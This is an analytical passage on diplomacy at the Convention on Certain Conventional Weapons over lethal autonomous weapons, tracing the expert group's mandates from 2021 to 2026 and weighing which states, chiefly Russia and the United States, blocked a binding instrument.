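Observers differed on who was to blame. Bruun blames the inflexibility of "some delegations" and reports that many participants saw Russia's opposition as a significant obstacle. Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of others, "India and Cuba in particular", which opposed most of the elements in the draft. Stop Killer Robots named the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, named the same four in nearly the same words, so its account is hardly independent. Article 36 (2021) blamed "a handful of states", and Acheson (2021), in *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference*, wrote of "a handful of militarised states".

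Cuba's inclusion is surprising because Bruun lists it among the supporters of a binding instrument, so it cannot have opposed Pecsteen's draft simply because it opposed a treaty. It may have seen a political declaration as a substitute for a treaty, or it may have been supporting Russia, as it did again at the Review Conference, according to Acheson's *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*. Campaigners had less reason to name Cuba because it shared their stated goal and they were concerned with the states blocking a treaty, whereas Boulanin was describing resistance to a particular text.

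The speakers' list partly supports the emphasis on Russia. On 8 December Russia spoke 15 times, the United Kingdom 10, India eight, and Cuba and the United States seven times each. Counting speeches is a crude measure, since a delegation may speak to save a paragraph as well as to delete it. The objections themselves are better evidence. Russia and India wanted the old mandate back, which ruled out the second step of Pecsteen's plan. India, Turkey and the United States rejected the declaration as drafted, and Russia took a similar view of it on 3 December. The evidence against the United Kingdom is weaker. It thought existing law largely sufficient and spoke often, but Bruun records no British objection to either step.

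Russia deserves the most blame, because only renewing the 2019 mandate would have met its demand. The American objections were easier to meet. Pecsteen could have shortened the declaration and added a few words to the mandate, as the parties did in 2023. But he would have had to make both changes even if Russia had agreed to everything, and the result would have been considerably weaker than the draft of 22 November.

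## The Sixth Review Conference and the mandate it adopted

The Sixth Review Conference met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021, and the French ambassador Yann Hwang presided. The expert group had finished five days earlier without recommending what it should do next, and its mandate expired that year. The conference had to write a new mandate or let the talks lapse. This helps explain why most delegations accepted a text they disliked.

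### Pecsteen and the conference's officers

Pecsteen presented the group's report on the first day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*. He spoke again on the second day in Main Committee II, which dealt with autonomous weapons. Russia spoke immediately after him both times. The list has no other entry for Pecsteen, and Belgium made no national statement in the general debate.

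The new mandate replaced the one Pecsteen had proposed in November, but it was not his text. The chair of Main Committee II circulated it as part of the committee's draft report, and UNODA lists the chair as the report's author. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists versions of the report from 14, 16 and 17 December. Delegations worked out the compromise in closed informal consultations, where Pecsteen may have advised them. The full conference, with Hwang presiding, adopted the mandate on 17 December.

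### The mandate clause by clause

Under the mandate's central sentence, the group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as quoted in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Governments could propose anything from a treaty to a handbook. "Elaborate" went further than "consider" because it let delegations work out a text together. But "possible" meant that the group did not have to produce any measures, and "by consensus" wrote each government's veto into the mandate.

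The group could also take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention". This made it hard to rule a proposal for a protocol out of order, and treaty supporters soon used the wording. In 2022 eleven states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, submitted a "Draft Protocol VI", and Chile and Mexico submitted elements for a legally binding instrument. Opponents of a treaty could rely on the next words, "and other options related to the normative and operational framework". Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a paper on principles and good practices. All these papers fitted the mandate, which gave the group no way to choose between them.

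*Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021) includes the draft mandate of 16 December, under which the group was to build on recommendations and conclusions "contained in the reports" of earlier sessions. Delegations removed those four words at the last moment. Pecsteen's summary was an annex to the 2021 report, so a delegation might have used the longer phrase to claim that the group should build on the summary. Russia, which objected that week to any mention of the summary, may have asked for the cut.

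The mandate also called for "bringing in expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects". The 2019 mandate had already included work in these three fields. Expert advice could help delegations write limits that armies can apply. It also suited governments that wanted more study before any new rule, since experts can always raise further questions. A separate sentence listed "relevant ethical perspectives" as a guide for the group, along with the UN Charter and humanitarian law. Each government could decide for itself which perspectives were "relevant".

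The group received ten meeting days in 2022, half as many as in 2021, provided the convention could pay for them. It had to meet in person, which settled the 2020 dispute over online sessions in favour of Russia and the others that had resisted them. The parties chose Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil as chair by silence procedure on 11 February 2022, because the conference had not named one.

The mandate omitted the word "negotiate". Under a negotiating mandate, members work on one text they intend to adopt, and a delegation that refuses to discuss the wording obstructs the agreed task. In 2022 the draft protocol was one of ten working papers, and opponents could comment on it and move on. Even if every delegation had supported it, the parties would have needed a further decision before they could adopt it as law. The mandate also omitted the "instrument" that Pecsteen had recommended, so the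 group did not have to aim for a single document.

### Disappointment and blame

Acheson reports that nearly every delegation that spoke on 16 December regretted the mandate's lack of ambition. Austria warned that the mandate's breadth, defended mainly as a way to accommodate very different views, carried a severe danger of protracted discussion. It found the idea that something is better than nothing "not very convincing" on so urgent an issue. Palestine added that delay is not neutral because it gives developers time to work before any rules exist. Palestine and Sierra Leone expected the global south to suffer most from these weapons.

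The United States replied that disappointment is not failure, and that multilateralism means recognising differences and working until states reach consensus. Acheson answered that the same few governments block consensus until the others give way. The American argument is sound only if governments that object might later agree, and after eight years of talks Austria had reason to doubt that.

On the last day, Switzerland read a joint closing statement for 16 states, which Reaching Critical Will names. Eleven were European, including Belgium and Germany, and the other five were Brazil, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Only six of the 16 were among the 40 states that Human Rights Watch (2021) listed as having called for new law on autonomous weapons. Russia and Cuba also used the consensus rule that week to block an Irish proposal for informal consultations on incendiary weapons.

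Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing negotiations. Stop Killer Robots blamed a minority "including the US and Russia" in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. The two accounts are not independent, because Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign. Campaigners were also inconsistent about the other countries. Earlier in December, Stop Killer Robots had named the United Kingdom, which is not on Human Rights Watch's list, but not Israel.

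The evidence of blocking is strongest for Russia and the United States. The American delegation proposed spending the next two years on a code of conduct, which would have postponed any treaty negotiations, and Human Rights Watch reports that the proposal received little support. Neither organisation named Japan, but Japan joined the American paper on good practices in 2022 and told the United Nations in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones. It probably shared the American position in 2021 without doing much of the blocking.

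The campaigners' counts of states in favour of a legal instrument also differ. Stop Killer Robots counted 68 and Human Rights Watch 40. The gap may come from joint statements, since Human Rights Watch noted that dozens more countries had endorsed new law only through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. Its list includes China "on use only", which suggests that China wanted to restrict the use of these weapons but not their development. That would help explain why observers have disagreed about whether China supports a treaty.

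### The lost year of 2022 and a new formula in 2023

The group's first session under the new mandate opened on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After two days delegations switched to an informal format, and they did not adopt an agenda until 25 July. The United Nations report does not give a reason or name a state that objected. Damico arranged informal meetings on six days between April and June to keep the discussion going. In July the group discussed the substance on two days, and on the second it also began work on its draft report. It therefore spent most of the ten days granted by the Review Conference on other matters.

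The results were small. The group recognised that a state is responsible for any internationally wrongful act involving lethal autonomous weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law. It recommended continuing its work under almost the same mandate, with an instruction to "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

Belgium no longer held the chair and could take sides again. It co-sponsored a working paper with 22 other states, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland. Twelve of the 13 members of the pro-treaty alliance formed in 2021 signed the paper. Belgium did not sign the "Draft Protocol VI" or the paper by France, Germany and their partners. It had moved closer to the states seeking a treaty but had not yet endorsed a treaty text.

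The parties renewed the group in November 2022 and gave it a more definite task a year later. The 2023 mandate, which United Nations (2025) quotes, told it to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The parties added the words "without prejudging its nature" to reassure governments that did not want the instrument to be a treaty. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands called this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group now had a single product to work on and until the end of 2026 to finish it. Elements are only the parts from which somebody might later build an instrument, so the parties had again postponed the decision to build one.

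An ordinary annual meeting rewrote the mandate after two years, though many people in 2021 assumed that states which missed their chance at a Review Conference would have to wait five years for another. Whether Russia and the United States would accept the wording mattered more than the timing.

### From elements to an instrument

By September 2025 Brazil had declared on behalf of 42 countries that the chair's rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that the number had passed 70 a year later. The group's consensus report of 4 September 2026 followed 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

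The expert group had again left its own future to a Review Conference, but this time it also had an agreed text to deliver. That gives the American argument of 2021 some support, since patient work did eventually produce agreement. Austria's warning had also come true. In September 2026 it told the preparatory meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", according to the United Nations transcript. Russia told the same meeting that the group should remain a forum for discussion.

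Governments arrived in November with different timetables. Belgium was now asking for a protocol, together with Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The seven states wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the chair of Main Committee II, Elmer Schialer of Peru, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a non-binding instrument with a first version by the end of 2029, arguing that states could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

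Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegations negotiated informally. Løvold (2026) describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for a Lex International newsletter. The group campaigns for new law, but the account is unusually precise about the wording.

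On Friday afternoon delegations were discussing a "framework protocol", a term that few of them understood. The pro-treaty majority then made a series of concessions. The proposal changed to a plain protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still instructed the group to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

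The adopted mandate gives the group until 2028. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the mandate based on the adopted version that the UN disarmament office published. The group must write an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. It must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

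| Year | Task given to the expert group | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Elaborate" possible measures | 10 days in 2022 |
| 2023 | "Formulate" elements of an instrument, nature left open | 30 days over 2024–2026 |
| 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument, nature left open | 10 days a year in 2027 and 2028 |

The 2021 and 2026 decisions both use the verb "elaborate", but they differ in what the group has to elaborate. In 2021 it was "possible measures", which could have meant several papers or none, whereas the group now has to write one instrument. Existing protocols were only an example to take into account in 2021, but the group must now advise on whether to adopt a new one. It has to agree on that advice by consensus, so a state that refuses a binding protocol can block the recommendation in 2028, just as it could block the word "negotiate" in 2026.

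Reactions in 2026 depended on which of these facts people emphasised. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward", as Ziegler records. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It had wanted a protocol to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, but the adopted text does not commit states to either ban.

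### Who resisted in 2021 and in 2026

Russia and the United States led the resistance both times, but their roles differed in 2026. Løvold blames them equally in his headline, but in his account of the final hours he attributes the decisive objections to Russia alone. The United States had argued for a weaker kind of instrument and a longer period of five years. It got neither the five years nor a guarantee that the instrument would be non-binding.

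Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that two EU diplomats told Politico the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. India, which Human Rights Watch had blamed in 2021, is missing from their list. Its absence is weak evidence that it had changed its position, because only two months earlier India had insisted on keeping lethality in the group's definition. France asked for a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" rather than a protocol, so neither had fully sided with the states seeking a treaty in the five years since Pecsteen's draft.

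The camp favouring binding rules had grown. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a total 30 higher than the campaign's figure for 2021. More governments were willing to negotiate some kind of instrument than to be bound by one. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, had called on the CCW parties to move to negotiations on an instrument, by 163 votes to 5 with nine abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against it, although the diplomats counted them among the opponents of binding rules.

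A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Belgium, Austria, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Many delegations had accepted the 2021 mandate for the same reason. The group is due to begin work on the instrument on 1 March 2027.
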